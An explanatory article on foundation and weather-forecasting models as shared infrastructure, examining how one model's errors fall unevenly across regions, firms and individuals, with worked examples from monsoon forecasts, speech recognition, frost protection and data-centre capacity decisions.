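# Foundation models as shared public infrastructure: how one model's errors fall unevenly on firms and people

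## What a shared model is and who depends on it

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others adapt to their own tasks. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known examples. A bank's customer-service system and an employer's tool for sorting job applications may run on the same model, and a flaw in that model can affect both, though not always equally. The bank may lose a few minutes of staff time to an error that keeps an applicant from getting a job. How much of this error each firm can correct itself, and who bears the losses from the rest, is partly a problem in machine learning and partly one in economics and law.

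*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. More than 100 people convened at Stanford University wrote this long survey of the field. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished on its own and serves as the common base for many systems. They observed that almost all the leading language-processing systems of the time were already built on a handful of models such as BERT, a convergence they called homogenization. Systems that share a base model inherit both its improvements and its defects.

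*Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) separates reliance on a few models from reliance on a few datasets and on a few organisations. The distinction matters because two firms that buy from rival companies may still face the same errors if both companies trained on much the same data.

One-to-many dependence also exists outside language models. A weather model predicts the weather and little else, so it is a foundation model only in a loose sense, yet airlines, farmers and power companies all act on what it predicts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Socially-Equitable Public Models*, use "public model" for any model whose outputs many parties put to their own purposes. The term *shared model* covers both cases: one foundation model or public forecasting model whose outputs or weights many independent firms use. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside a model that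 training adjusts.)

### How a provider trains the model and how firms adapt it

The organisation that trains and releases the model is the *provider*. Its first step is pretraining, mostly by self-supervision: the provider hides part of the data and trains the model to predict it from the rest. BERT learned to fill in missing words. The GPT models learned to predict the next one. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answer, and that is why the method can absorb so much of it. For next-word prediction the provider adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

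$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

a sum in which each term grows as the model gives less probability to the word $w_t$ that in fact came next. Nothing in the sum refers to what anyone will do with the prediction. A wrong word in a recipe and a wrong word in a prescription count the same, if the model gave the right word the same probability in both.

In post-training, the next stage, providers train language models further on written examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This stage adds the provider's judgement about which answers are useful, so a hospital and a debt collector that use the same model start from the same judgement.

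Each of them is a *downstream firm*, a business that adapts the shared model or acts on its predictions. *Adaptation* is whatever the firm does to fit the model to its task. The cheapest form is prompting, in which the firm writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, into the model's input without changing its weights. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a well-tuned prompt is worth around 100 labelled training examples.

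A firm with its own labelled data can train a small layer on top of the shared model. It runs each case $x$ through the model, takes the list of numbers $h(x)$ that the model computes internally (its "features"), and fits only $W$ and $b$ in the prediction $\hat{y} = W h(x) + b$, leaving $h$ unchanged. The firm can choose how much weight to give each feature, but it cannot restore a distinction that the features have lost. If two job applicants have the same $h(x)$, they will get the same prediction whatever $W$ and $b$ the firm chooses.

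Fine-tuning changes some or all of the shared model's weights by training it further on the firm's data. Lightweight methods train only a small set of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, for instance, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Bommasani and colleagues report that lightweight methods sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many parameters. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs far more memory, as well as complete access to the model.

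The provider controls that access. Many providers keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) treats this arrangement as a supply chain. The downstream firm cleans and uploads its data, and the provider trains the model on its own computers. The firm pays once for the training and again each time it uses the fine-tuned model. The paper's example is the AI legal assistant. For one of these, CoCounsel, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions.

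Most firms may never reshape the shared model to suit their own objectives. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 organisations that used AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using software tools. Fourteen of the 20 used a model without fine-tuning it, and 17 used closed models, whose weights the provider does not release. Prompting needed less data than fine-tuning and held up better when models were upgraded. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and the Americas, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Even so, the figures cast doubt on the idea that every firm adapts the model to its own ends.

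### What "public" means, and whether the model is infrastructure

People call a model public for different reasons. It may be open to use, free or for a fee. Claude is public in this sense in late 2026, because a firm can pay to send it requests, though Anthropic holds the weights and sets the terms. Or the provider may publish the weights, so that others can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Google, a private company, has done this with NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere.

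In the remaining sense, a model is public because public bodies own or fund it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation supported by 35 states, owns and runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It put AIFS into operation in February 2025 alongside its older physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025) and moved to version 2 on 12 May 2026. AIFS is also public in the other senses. Anyone may reuse and sell the forecasts in ECMWF's *Open data* if they credit the source, and the weights are free to download. The newest addition, on 4 December 2026, was an experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, also with open weights (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). ECMWF adapted it from its medium-range AI model, training it on weather records from 1979 to 2015 and then fine-tuning it on later ones.

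A model can fit one of these senses without fitting another. For example, a government could pay for a model and keep it secret. None of these senses gives users a say in what the provider trains the model to do well. A farmer in India can use AIFS for free but has no vote on it, because ECMWF answers to its member states and India is not one of them.

A shared model resembles infrastructure such as a road network in several respects. It costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to use again, and its value comes mostly from what other people do with it. One firm can use a copy of the weights without reducing what is available to another. Firms also build around the model they depend on, including its quirks. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because its prompts and tests fitted the old models' behaviour and an upgrade could break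 them.

The comparison with public infrastructure is misleading in other respects. A water company usually has a legal duty to serve, whereas the provider of a closed model can generally raise the price, change the model or retire it. Customers also have more freedom with models. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of the deployed systems combined several models, whereas few households have a second water main. A firm that has a model's weights can rebuild its own copy without affecting anyone else's, but rebuilding a bridge affects everyone who uses it. Engineers can also say what load a beam will bear, while foundation models have no comparable rating for a given firm's intended use. Bommasani and colleagues asked for something similar, in the form of documented test results modeled on the data sheets for metals and plastics.

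### From the provider to the farmer

The third party in the chain, after the provider and the downstream firm, is the *affected person*, about whom or for whom the firm decides with the model's help. In hiring, this is the applicant. The chain is easier to see with a weather forecast, because everyone can check the outcome a few weeks later.

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers. *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* is the fullest account, but it comes from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation of the models and has an interest in a good result. The Chicago team and its partners tested seven models on nearly 60 monsoon seasons and chose ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, neither of which was built to tell Indian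 smallholders when to sow. They blended the two with more than a century of Indian rainfall statistics to estimate the probability that sustained rain would arrive on given dates up to 30 days ahead. This too is adaptation, since it adds a statistical layer to other people's models. The ministry was in the position of a downstream firm, although it sold nothing.

Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, got the message on his phone, prepared his land earlier than he otherwise would have, and switched to more lucrative crops because he now expected a long enough season. That year the rains reached southern India early, moved north for about a week and then stopped for close to three weeks. The forecast had predicted this pause. If it hadn't, a farmer who sowed because of the early rain could have lost the seed and perhaps much of the season's income. The ministry would have lost some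 trust, but ECMWF would have lost no revenue, because it gives its forecasts away. When the institute published its account, no one yet knew how many farmers had read the messages and changed their plans, but surveys were planned.

Grid operators also use weather forecasts, but errors affect them differently than they affect farmers. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a tool called Quartz Solar to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead and decide how much generation to hold in reserve. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* estimates that better forecasts save about £30 million a year. The non-profit Open Climate Fix developed Quartz Solar, which is a different system from AIFS, using satellite images and weather data. Its *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) reports that the tool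 has halved the large errors. When a forecast overestimates sunshine, the operator has to call on backup at the last minute, often from fossil-fuel plants. This is expensive, but the expense is spread over millions of electricity bills. Quartz Solar also updates its forecast every minute, whereas a farmer who has already sown a field cannot reverse that decision.

### How errors fall unevenly

The examples of the farmer, the grid operator and the job applicant show that "uneven" can mean several things. The most familiar is a difference in accuracy between groups or places. A language model, for example, may misread one dialect more often than another. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*, the ensemble version of AIFS has a horizontal resolution of about 31 kilometres. A rainy slope and the dry valley behind it can therefore get much the same forecast. Most research on fairness in machine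 learning deals with this kind of unevenness, particularly gaps in accuracy between groups defined by a sensitive characteristic.

The same error can also harm some firms more than others. Liu and colleagues give the example of a traffic model whose forecasts serve commuters, public services and environmental regulators at once. The same wrong forecast makes commuters lose time and fuel, puts public services behind schedule, and leads regulators to misjudge emissions. Each one's *regret* is the loss from the decision it based on the forecast minus the loss from the best decision it could have made knowing the truth. One firm can bear most of the regret even when the model is equally accurate for all of them.

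Errors by many firms can also fall on the same person. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, one qualified applicant in 100,000 will be wrongly rejected by all five. If all five use one model in the same way and share its errors exactly, the figure is one in ten. An auditor who examined any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

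The legal concept of *disparate impact* covers part of this. A neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial group or one sex, whatever the intent behind it. (In British and European law, the term is indirect discrimination.) In the classic American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that the requirements had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it had meant to discriminate.

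Intentional discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, depends on the reason for a decision. An employer commits it by telling a model to mark down women, for example. But a model that marks down career gaps may reject more women even if the employer never told it to disadvantage them. In that case the evidence starts with outcomes, often with the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Even if the ratio is low, the employer can still try to show that the practice is necessary for the job. The distinction between intent and outcome matters a lot with a shared model, because intent is very hard to find when the provider never saw the vacancy and the employer never chose the features the model uses.

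Disparate impact law, however, protects groups of people, so a small firm that loses more than its competitors from the same bad forecast has no claim under it. The applicant whom all five employers reject may also have no claim if the people the model misjudges share no protected characteristic.

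## Why a shared model is more accurate for some users than for others

Providers usually train a model to have the lowest possible average error, and a group that supplies few of the training examples has little influence on that average. Take a model that predicts the date on which the monsoon reaches a village. Its training data cover 900 villages near the coast, where the rain arrives on 1 June, and 100 villages inland, where it arrives on 11 June. Suppose nothing in the model's inputs distinguishes the two, so that it has to predict the same date for all of them. If that date is $c$ days after 1 June, the mean squared error is

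$$L(c) = 0.9\,c^2 + 0.1\,(c - 10)^2.$$

The slope, $1.8c + 0.2(c - 10)$, is zero at $c = 1$, so the model predicts 2 June, which is one day wrong for the coast and nine days wrong inland. Because its error is nine times as large, each inland village contributes nine times as much to the slope as a coastal one, with the opposite sign. There are nine times as many coastal villages, so the two groups' contributions cancel.

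The average squared error is then 9. A prediction of 6 June would be five days wrong for everyone, but the average would rise to 25, so a provider that compares models by average squared error would reject it. If the provider minimises the mean absolute error instead, the model predicts 1 June, which is even worse for the inland farmers because all of the error falls on them.

More information can end this conflict. If the model also knew each village's distance from the sea, it could predict both dates correctly. The smaller group would still get less accurate predictions if the dates varied from year to year, because the model would have fewer examples from it. With a standard deviation of six days, an average over $n$ independent examples has a typical error of $6/\sqrt{n}$ days, which is 0.2 days for 900 coastal examples and 0.6 days for 100 inland ones. And if the inland records are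 wrong, the model will learn the wrong dates however large it is.

### What AI weather models learn from

Unreliable records are a serious problem for AI weather models, most of which learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1950. To make it, ECMWF runs a physics-based forecast a few hours ahead, corrects it towards the observations from those hours, and starts the next forecast from the corrected state. The result, called a reanalysis, has a value for every place and hour, including places where nobody measured anything. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that this makes the data look equally reliable everywhere, though they are not. Observations keep the values close to what happened where stations are dense, but the values depend much more on the physics-based forecast where stations are sparse.

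Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training itself favours the Global North, because data-dense regions dominate the error that the model learns to reduce. They do not test this, and it doesn't follow from the way these models learn. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the error that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, is trained to reduce. The formula weights squared errors by each grid cell's area, not by its number of weather stations, so a square kilometre of Chad counts as much as one of France, and the oceans count for more than all the land. A different imbalance seems more likely, because squared errors tend to be largest where the weather changes most. The middle latitudes, where most rich countries lie, therefore probably influence training more than the tropics do.

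In the Ethiopian Highlands, a few stations can distort the reconstruction. To estimate the temperature near the ground, ECMWF's software compares readings from the 50 nearest stations with the forecast and adds a weighted sum of the differences. It typically has only 20 to 30 readings for an area of about 700 by 700 kilometres there, so one station can shift the temperature across a large region. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, found that a cluster of stations in the area reports at irregular hours. The software usually rejects these readings as implausible, but sometimes it accepts them and compares them with a forecast for a different hour. This made ERA5 too warm on about 7% of mornings between 2014 and 2016, by as much as 5°C. The researchers noticed the error because GraphCast's forecasts correctly differed from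 the ERA5 data it was trained on. GraphCast mostly did not reproduce the false jumps, though its forecasts for the region were slightly worse.

Occasional errors like these can largely average out in training, but consistent ones do not. ERA5's rainfall has several consistent errors because it comes from the forecasting model's physics and not from rain gauges. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ERA5 shows rain in the tropics about twice as often as satellite products do. ERA5 also underestimates, by 25–34%, the rain from the large storm clusters that bring more than half of tropical rainfall. Rich countries are affected too, since ERA5's heaviest rain is too weak in the central and eastern United States as well as in India, Brazil and West Africa.

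Schmitt and colleagues, most of them at Google, then retrained ECMWF's AIFS with satellite estimates in place of ERA5's rainfall, keeping the architecture and the form of the loss. At one day ahead, the new model, Laxmi, had 19% less error than AIFS on a score that compares the whole range of forecast probabilities with the rain that fell. In seven of ten Indian storms, Laxmi gave the best forecast of where rain would exceed 150 millimetres. ECMWF's physics-based model was best in two and AIFS in one. Since so little else changed, the rainfall data probably account for most of the improvement. But the test favoured Laxmi, because the "true" rainfall came from the same satellite product it had trained on. At 250 millimetres, the physics-based model gave the best forecast as often as Laxmi did.

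Errors in the recorded data limit what a provider can achieve by giving neglected regions more weight in training. If the recorded rain over West Africa is weaker than the real rain, a model that gives the region more weight will reproduce that error more faithfully. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore put much of their emphasis on better observations, alongside a public infrastructure for climate data.

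### Are forecasts worse in poor countries?

The gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries is older than AI forecasting. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2023) found that physics-based temperature forecasts made seven days ahead in high-income countries were, on average, more accurate than those made one day ahead in low-income countries. Forecasts had improved steadily since 1985, but the gap had persisted. Poorer countries had fewer weather stations and fewer radiosondes (the instruments weather balloons carry), and their stations and radiosondes reported less often. Lower spending is part of the reason. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* (2024) cites an estimate that low-income countries spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather and climate services than high-income countries, although they spend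 more as a share of GDP.

More weather stations would not close the whole gap, because tropical weather is harder to predict. Keane (2025), in *Mid‐Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications*, explains that weather outside the tropics depends mostly on rotating systems thousands of kilometres across, which remain fairly stable for days, whereas tropical weather depends on storms tens of kilometres across that develop within hours. A revised version of *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* lists both this difficulty and the shortage of observations as causes of the gap. In a comment under the blog post *Why Weather Forecasts Have Gotten So Good*, Shrader attributed much of the gap between rich and poor countries to the tropics. It is still unclear how much of the gap would remain if every country had weather stations like Germany's.

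The most detailed test so far found the reverse of this gap at most forecast ranges, although one would expect AI models to inherit it. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) compared the 2020 forecasts of six AI models (GraphCast, Keisler, Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN, FuXi and NeuralGCM) with ERA5 at every 12-hour step up to ten days ahead. The comparison covered the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up and a measure of the pressure pattern at about 5.5 kilometres. The root mean square error (RMSE) was calculated separately for 231 countries and territories, 23 subregions, four income groups, and land and water, rather than averaged over the globe.

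From these errors they built two measures of fairness. One is the gap between the worst-served and best-served group,

$$G = \max_s \mathrm{RMSE}_s - \min_s \mathrm{RMSE}_s,$$

and the other is the variance of the errors across groups. Both are zero when every group has the same error, so a model that was 3°C wrong everywhere would get a perfect score. All six models had gaps on every attribute, and the gaps grew quickly after about three days. FuXi was generally the most even from about a week ahead, and NeuralGCM at short range. For GraphCast's temperature forecasts, the gap $G$ in °C was:

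| Groups compared | 12 hours | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.67 | 4.51 |
| Subregions | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 4.08 |
| Income groups | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| Land and water | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The gap is bound to be wider among 231 territories than among four income groups, because a larger set has more chances of including an extreme value. But removing outliers did not change the overall pattern.

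At 12 hours, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, with one negligible exception. By 48 hours the pattern had reversed, and error rose with country income group in all six models, for both temperature and pressure. The difference kept growing after that. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a bias against high-income countries and leave its causes to later work.

### How the choice of yardstick changes the answer

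Much of the reversal probably comes from measuring error in degrees. Suppose the temperature in a northern country varies around its seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 6°C, and the forecast has an RMSE of 3°C. In a tropical country the standard deviation is 1.5°C and the RMSE is 1.2°C. The tropical forecast has the smaller error, but it is hardly better than telling people to expect the normal temperature. One way to express this is the share of the variance that the forecast removes:

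$$1 - \frac{3^2}{6^2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{1.2^2}{1.5^2} = 0.36.$$

By this measure, the northern country is much better served. *On the link between mean state biases and prediction skill*, a study of tropical forecasts, notes that RMSE can depend on how much a quantity varies. The anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal match the actual ones, generally doesn't.

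The effect should grow with the length of the forecast. Ten days ahead, a model can predict little beyond the seasonal normal, so its error is close to the natural variation of the place, which is larger in most rich countries. SAFE's result and Linsenmeier and Shrader's can therefore both be true, because poor countries may have smaller errors in degrees and still get less useful forecasts. A firm whose costs depend on the number of degrees would still care about the error in degrees, so the right measure depends on the user.

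SAFE's other limitation is that it treats ERA5, the dataset all six models trained on, as the truth. If the air over a town without a weather station is at 31°C, but ERA5 puts it at 28°C and the model predicts 28.2°C, the benchmark records an error of 0.2°C instead of 2.8°C. Such errors are most likely to go unnoticed where observations are sparse, so SAFE overstates the models' accuracy in many poor countries. Finding out by how much would require independent measurements.

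The conference poster *Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) examined who gained from the switch to AI. It compared AIFS with the high-resolution version of ECMWF's physics-based model, again using ERA5 as the truth. The first standard was that AIFS should be equally likely to improve the forecast in rich and poor places. The second was that income should not predict improvement after accounting for factors such as latitude and elevation. The poster reported that AIFS was better across most regions and populations but did not fully meet either standard. On average, it worked best in densely populated, high-income areas.

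A later ECMWF comparison, *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025), does not clearly confirm this. It counted the places where AIFS predicted temperatures near the ground better than the physics-based model in the summer of 2025, then compared the share of such places in each category with the share overall. In the northern middle latitudes, AIFS's advantage was least widespread in high-income areas, out of the four categories tested. Altitude mattered more in the north, where AIFS did better over flat land, and the difference between land and sea mattered more in the south.

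Ben Bouallègue and colleagues call the income signal weak and say that more days of data would make it more robust. They also left out the tropics, where most low-income countries are, and measured forecast errors against ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement with the earlier study. For now, it is safer to say that AIFS improved forecasts in most places than that it favoured richer ones.

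Some of the evidence from Africa is encouraging. *FuXi Weather* (2024) reports a year of central African forecasts by the Chinese AI system of that name. Its anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for useful skill, for all ten days, while ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model was skilful for only about two days. Nath and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for rainfall across the continent, with AI models beating the physics-based model by about 5% at the median. They applied the same statistical correction to each model before scoring it, and used three rainfall datasets because Africa has too few gauges for any single dataset to be reliable. The AI models did better in wet regions and worse on dry, high ground, where the physics-based model's finer grid represents the mountains better.

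The correction also changed how the AI models compared. GraphCast, which produces a single forecast, performed about as well overall as the newer FGN, which produces a range of possible outcomes, although FGN was still better at longer lead times. A national weather service that corrects a shared model with its own data therefore can't tell from a global ranking which model will work best for it. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) calls for tests based on the decisions people make with forecasts.

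### Language and speech

Language models are closer to the village example. In next-word prediction, every word of training text counts equally, so a language that supplies one word in a thousand has about a thousandth of the weight. Sharing a model can still help that language's speakers, because the model can reuse what it learned from related languages. Mozaffari and colleagues warn that climate chatbots may reproduce the geographic and linguistic imbalances of the scientific reports they draw on, but they do not measure the effect.

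Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system that Meta released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that the system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of those languages, which leaves roughly 350 with a higher error rate.

People who speak the same language can also get very different results. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The researchers suspected that the systems had trained on too little speech from Black Americans. These systems are now old, and the figures may no longer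 hold. But an employer that used one of them to screen recorded interviews would have started with a worse transcript for many Black applicants, before applying any criteria of its own.

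## How the same error costs one firm more than another

A firm's regret depends on the decision it bases on a forecast as well as on the forecast's error. Suppose firm $m$ must choose an *action* $a$, such as covering a crop or leaving it uncovered, before it learns the outcome $y$. Its cost, $K_m(a, y)$, depends on both. The firm picks the action $\hat a_m$ that looks cheapest according to the shared model's forecast. Its regret, as Liu and colleagues define it, is then

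$$R_m = K_m(\hat a_m, y) - \min_a K_m(a, y).$$

The forecast affects a firm's regret only through the action the firm takes. If the firm would have taken the same action with a correct forecast, its regret is zero, however large the error.

$K_m$ includes only the firm's own costs. An employer with 50 equally good applicants for one job loses almost nothing when a model wrongly marks one of them down, because it can hire another. The rejected applicant may lose a year's income, but that loss is not part of the employer's regret. The rest of this section compares losses between firms.

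### When to pay for protection

Meteorologists have studied the simplest version of this problem for about a century. A firm can pay $C$ to protect itself against frost, or it can take the risk and lose $L$ if frost comes. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this cost-loss model to work by Ångström in 1922. If the forecast probability of frost is $q$, protection costs $C$ and going without it costs $qL$ on average, so the firm should protect itself when

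$$q > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that this rule gives the best results over many decisions. Glahn (2004), a former colleague of both men at the US Weather Bureau, calls their paper a landmark.

Suppose the true risk of frost is 0.2, the shared model forecasts 0.3, and an unprotected firm would lose 100 in a frost. A firm whose protection costs 25 buys it when the forecast risk is above 0.25, so it buys protection here. Going unprotected would have cost it 20 on average, so the error costs it 5 on average. A firm whose protection costs 60 would go unprotected with either forecast, and one whose protection costs 10 would buy it with either, so the error costs these two firms nothing.

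The "truth" in this example is the true risk of 0.2, not whether frost occurs on a given night. A firm that knew in advance which nights would be frosty would pay 25 on one night in five, or 5 a night on average. If it knew only the true risk, the same firm would pay 20 a night on average. The extra 15 comes from the unpredictability of the weather, and the model's error adds only a further 5.

If $r$ is the true risk, a firm's expected regret is $|C - rL|$ when its threshold lies between $r$ and $q$, and zero otherwise. Now imagine many firms that each stand to lose 100, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Nine in ten would lose nothing from the error above. The others would lose anything from almost nothing to almost 10, with an average of 5. Across all the firms, the average is

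$$\frac{L\,(q - r)^2}{2} = \frac{100 \times 0.1^2}{2} = 0.5.$$

The squared error of the probability therefore tracks the average regret of such a population, but it does not show that one firm in ten bears all of it. Similarly, Richardson reports that the Brier skill score, a standard measure based on the squared error of probability forecasts, equals the overall value of the forecasts to users whose thresholds are evenly spread.

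### Where real thresholds lie

Real thresholds do not seem to be evenly spread. Richardson lists the few that researchers had estimated from financial decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are below 0.2, so forecasting 0.3 instead of 0.2 would not have changed any of these decisions.

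A smaller error at a lower probability can do more harm. Suppose the true risk of rain is 0.10 and the model puts it at 0.02. The squared error is 0.0064, compared with 0.01 in the earlier example. A raisin grower with 100 at stake could protect the crop for 3, but relies on the forecast, leaves it exposed and loses 10 on average, a regret of 7. The same error would make no difference to a user with the road gritters' threshold of 0.125, because both probabilities are below it.

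Forecasts with a poor overall score can still be valuable to some users. Richardson examined ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which fell on about 2% of occasions in the winter of 2001–02. Their Brier skill score was 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than knowing how often such rain falls. Yet the users who gained most, those with low thresholds, got around 60% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought them.

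The choice of score can also affect which improvements a provider pays for. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and the share of runs that produce rain gives its probability. In an idealised study that Richardson describes, the Brier skill score improved little beyond 30 to 50 runs, but for a rare event, users with mostly low thresholds could potentially benefit from several hundred. A provider that looked only at the Brier score could therefore stop adding runs when more would still help the raisin growers. Forecasting systems have changed since then, but the value of extra runs still depends on users' thresholds.

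A provider that issues only "rain" or "no rain" chooses one threshold for everybody. Carter assumed that forecasters predict whichever is more likely, which suits a user whose protection costs half the possible loss. No trade on Richardson's list is close to that proportion. When Richardson tested a single yes-or-no forecast of more than one millimetre of rain, users with a threshold of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Every user did better with probabilities if each applied its own threshold. A vendor that gives employers a "recommended" label instead of a score makes much the same choice for them.

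The rule also assumes that a firm cares only about its average cost over many decisions. Carter notes that an operator with little capital may want to protect itself more often than the rule calls for, to avoid a run of losses. An orchard that would go bankrupt after two bad frosts cannot average its losses over 20 years. The cost-loss model therefore probably understates what missed warnings cost small firms.

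### A data centre that chooses how much capacity to run

Yes-or-no decisions leave many firms unaffected by an error. When a firm chooses an amount, almost any error costs it something. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a data centre decides how much computing capacity $p$ to run for a workload $w$. More capacity shortens the delay but uses more electricity, and the shared model predicts the carbon intensity $c$ of that electricity. The data centre minimises

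$$p\,c + \lambda\,\frac{w}{p - w}, \qquad p > w.$$

The first term is the data centre's carbon emissions. The second is the processing delay multiplied by $\lambda$, the weight that the data centre puts on delay. The delay grows without limit as capacity falls towards the workload. Liu and colleagues gave 50 simulated data centres weights from 2 to 100 to test a training method that evens out losses across data centres. The algebra below starts from their formula but is not taken from their paper.

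The data centre has only the forecast $\hat c$, so it sets the slope of its predicted cost to zero:

$$\hat c - \frac{\lambda w}{(p - w)^2} = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = w + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda w}{\hat c}}.$$

At the true carbon intensity, this capacity costs

$$cw + \sqrt{\lambda w}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{\hat c}} + \sqrt{\hat c}\right).$$

With a perfect forecast, $\hat c = c$, the cost would be $cw + 2\sqrt{\lambda w c}$. Subtracting this from the cost above leaves

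$$R = \sqrt{\lambda w}\;\frac{\left(\sqrt{\hat c} - \sqrt{c}\right)^2}{\sqrt{\hat c}}.$$

The fraction depends only on the forecast and the truth, so it is the same for every data centre that uses the forecast. The factor $\sqrt{\lambda w}$ depends only on the data centre. Take two with a workload of 1, when the true carbon intensity is 1 and the forecast is 1.44:

| | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
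|---|---|---|
| Best capacity | 2.41 | 11.00 |
| Capacity chosen using the forecast | 2.18 | 9.33 |
| Reduction in emissions | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Increase in weighted delay | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| Regret | 0.047 | 0.333 |
| Regret as a share of the lowest possible cost | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Both data centres run too little capacity because their operators overestimate how dirty the electricity is, so the delay at each is 20% longer than it should be. Regret is seven times as large for the operator that puts more weight on delay.

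As a share of each data centre's costs, however, the two regrets are almost equal, because even with a perfect forecast the second would have a cost of 21, against 3.8 for the first. Whether the error affects them unequally therefore depends on the measure. A provider that wants to reduce the total loss should look at absolute regret. For judging whether an error could put a firm out of business, regret relative to the firm's costs or profits is more informative.

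The cost of an error also depends on a firm's size. If two data centres put the same weight on delay and one has four times the workload, the larger centre has twice the total regret but half the regret per unit of work. The smaller centre loses less money, but its higher loss per unit of work may make it harder to compete.

The formula also shows what a provider misses if it trains the model on squared error. A forecast of 0.56 is as far from the truth as a forecast of 1.44, so both have the same squared error. But the regret at $\lambda = 100$ rises from 0.333 to about 0.846, because the data centre now runs much more capacity than it needs. For a small error $e = \hat c - c$, the regret is approximately

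$$R \approx \frac{\sqrt{\lambda w}\; e^2}{4\,c^{3/2}}.$$

Regret here grows with the squared error, but the multiplier depends on how clean the electricity is. If the carbon intensity is a quarter as high, the same small error causes eight times as much regret. A data centre on a clean grid therefore needs a more precise forecast, in absolute terms, than one supplied mostly by coal.

### When the better model depends on the decision

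Firms that lose different amounts from the same error may also disagree about which of two models is better. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested this with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a machine-learning model, ArchesWeatherGen. They used 50 runs of each for 2021, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead, to simulate decisions in Europe about frost, heat and wind power. For each forecast, they chose the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 runs, then calculated what it would have cost in the weather that followed.

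In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect a crop. The crop dies at or below a threshold temperature and is safe three degrees above it, with partial damage in between. Raeth and Ludwig varied both the threshold, from −4°C to 4°C, and the cost of a missed frost relative to the cost of needless protection. ArchesWeatherGen and the physics-based model predicted temperature about equally well 15 days ahead, by a standard score for probability forecasts. But decisions based on ArchesWeatherGen cost up to 15% less for hardy crops, which only a severe frost kills, and up to 11% more for sensitive crops.

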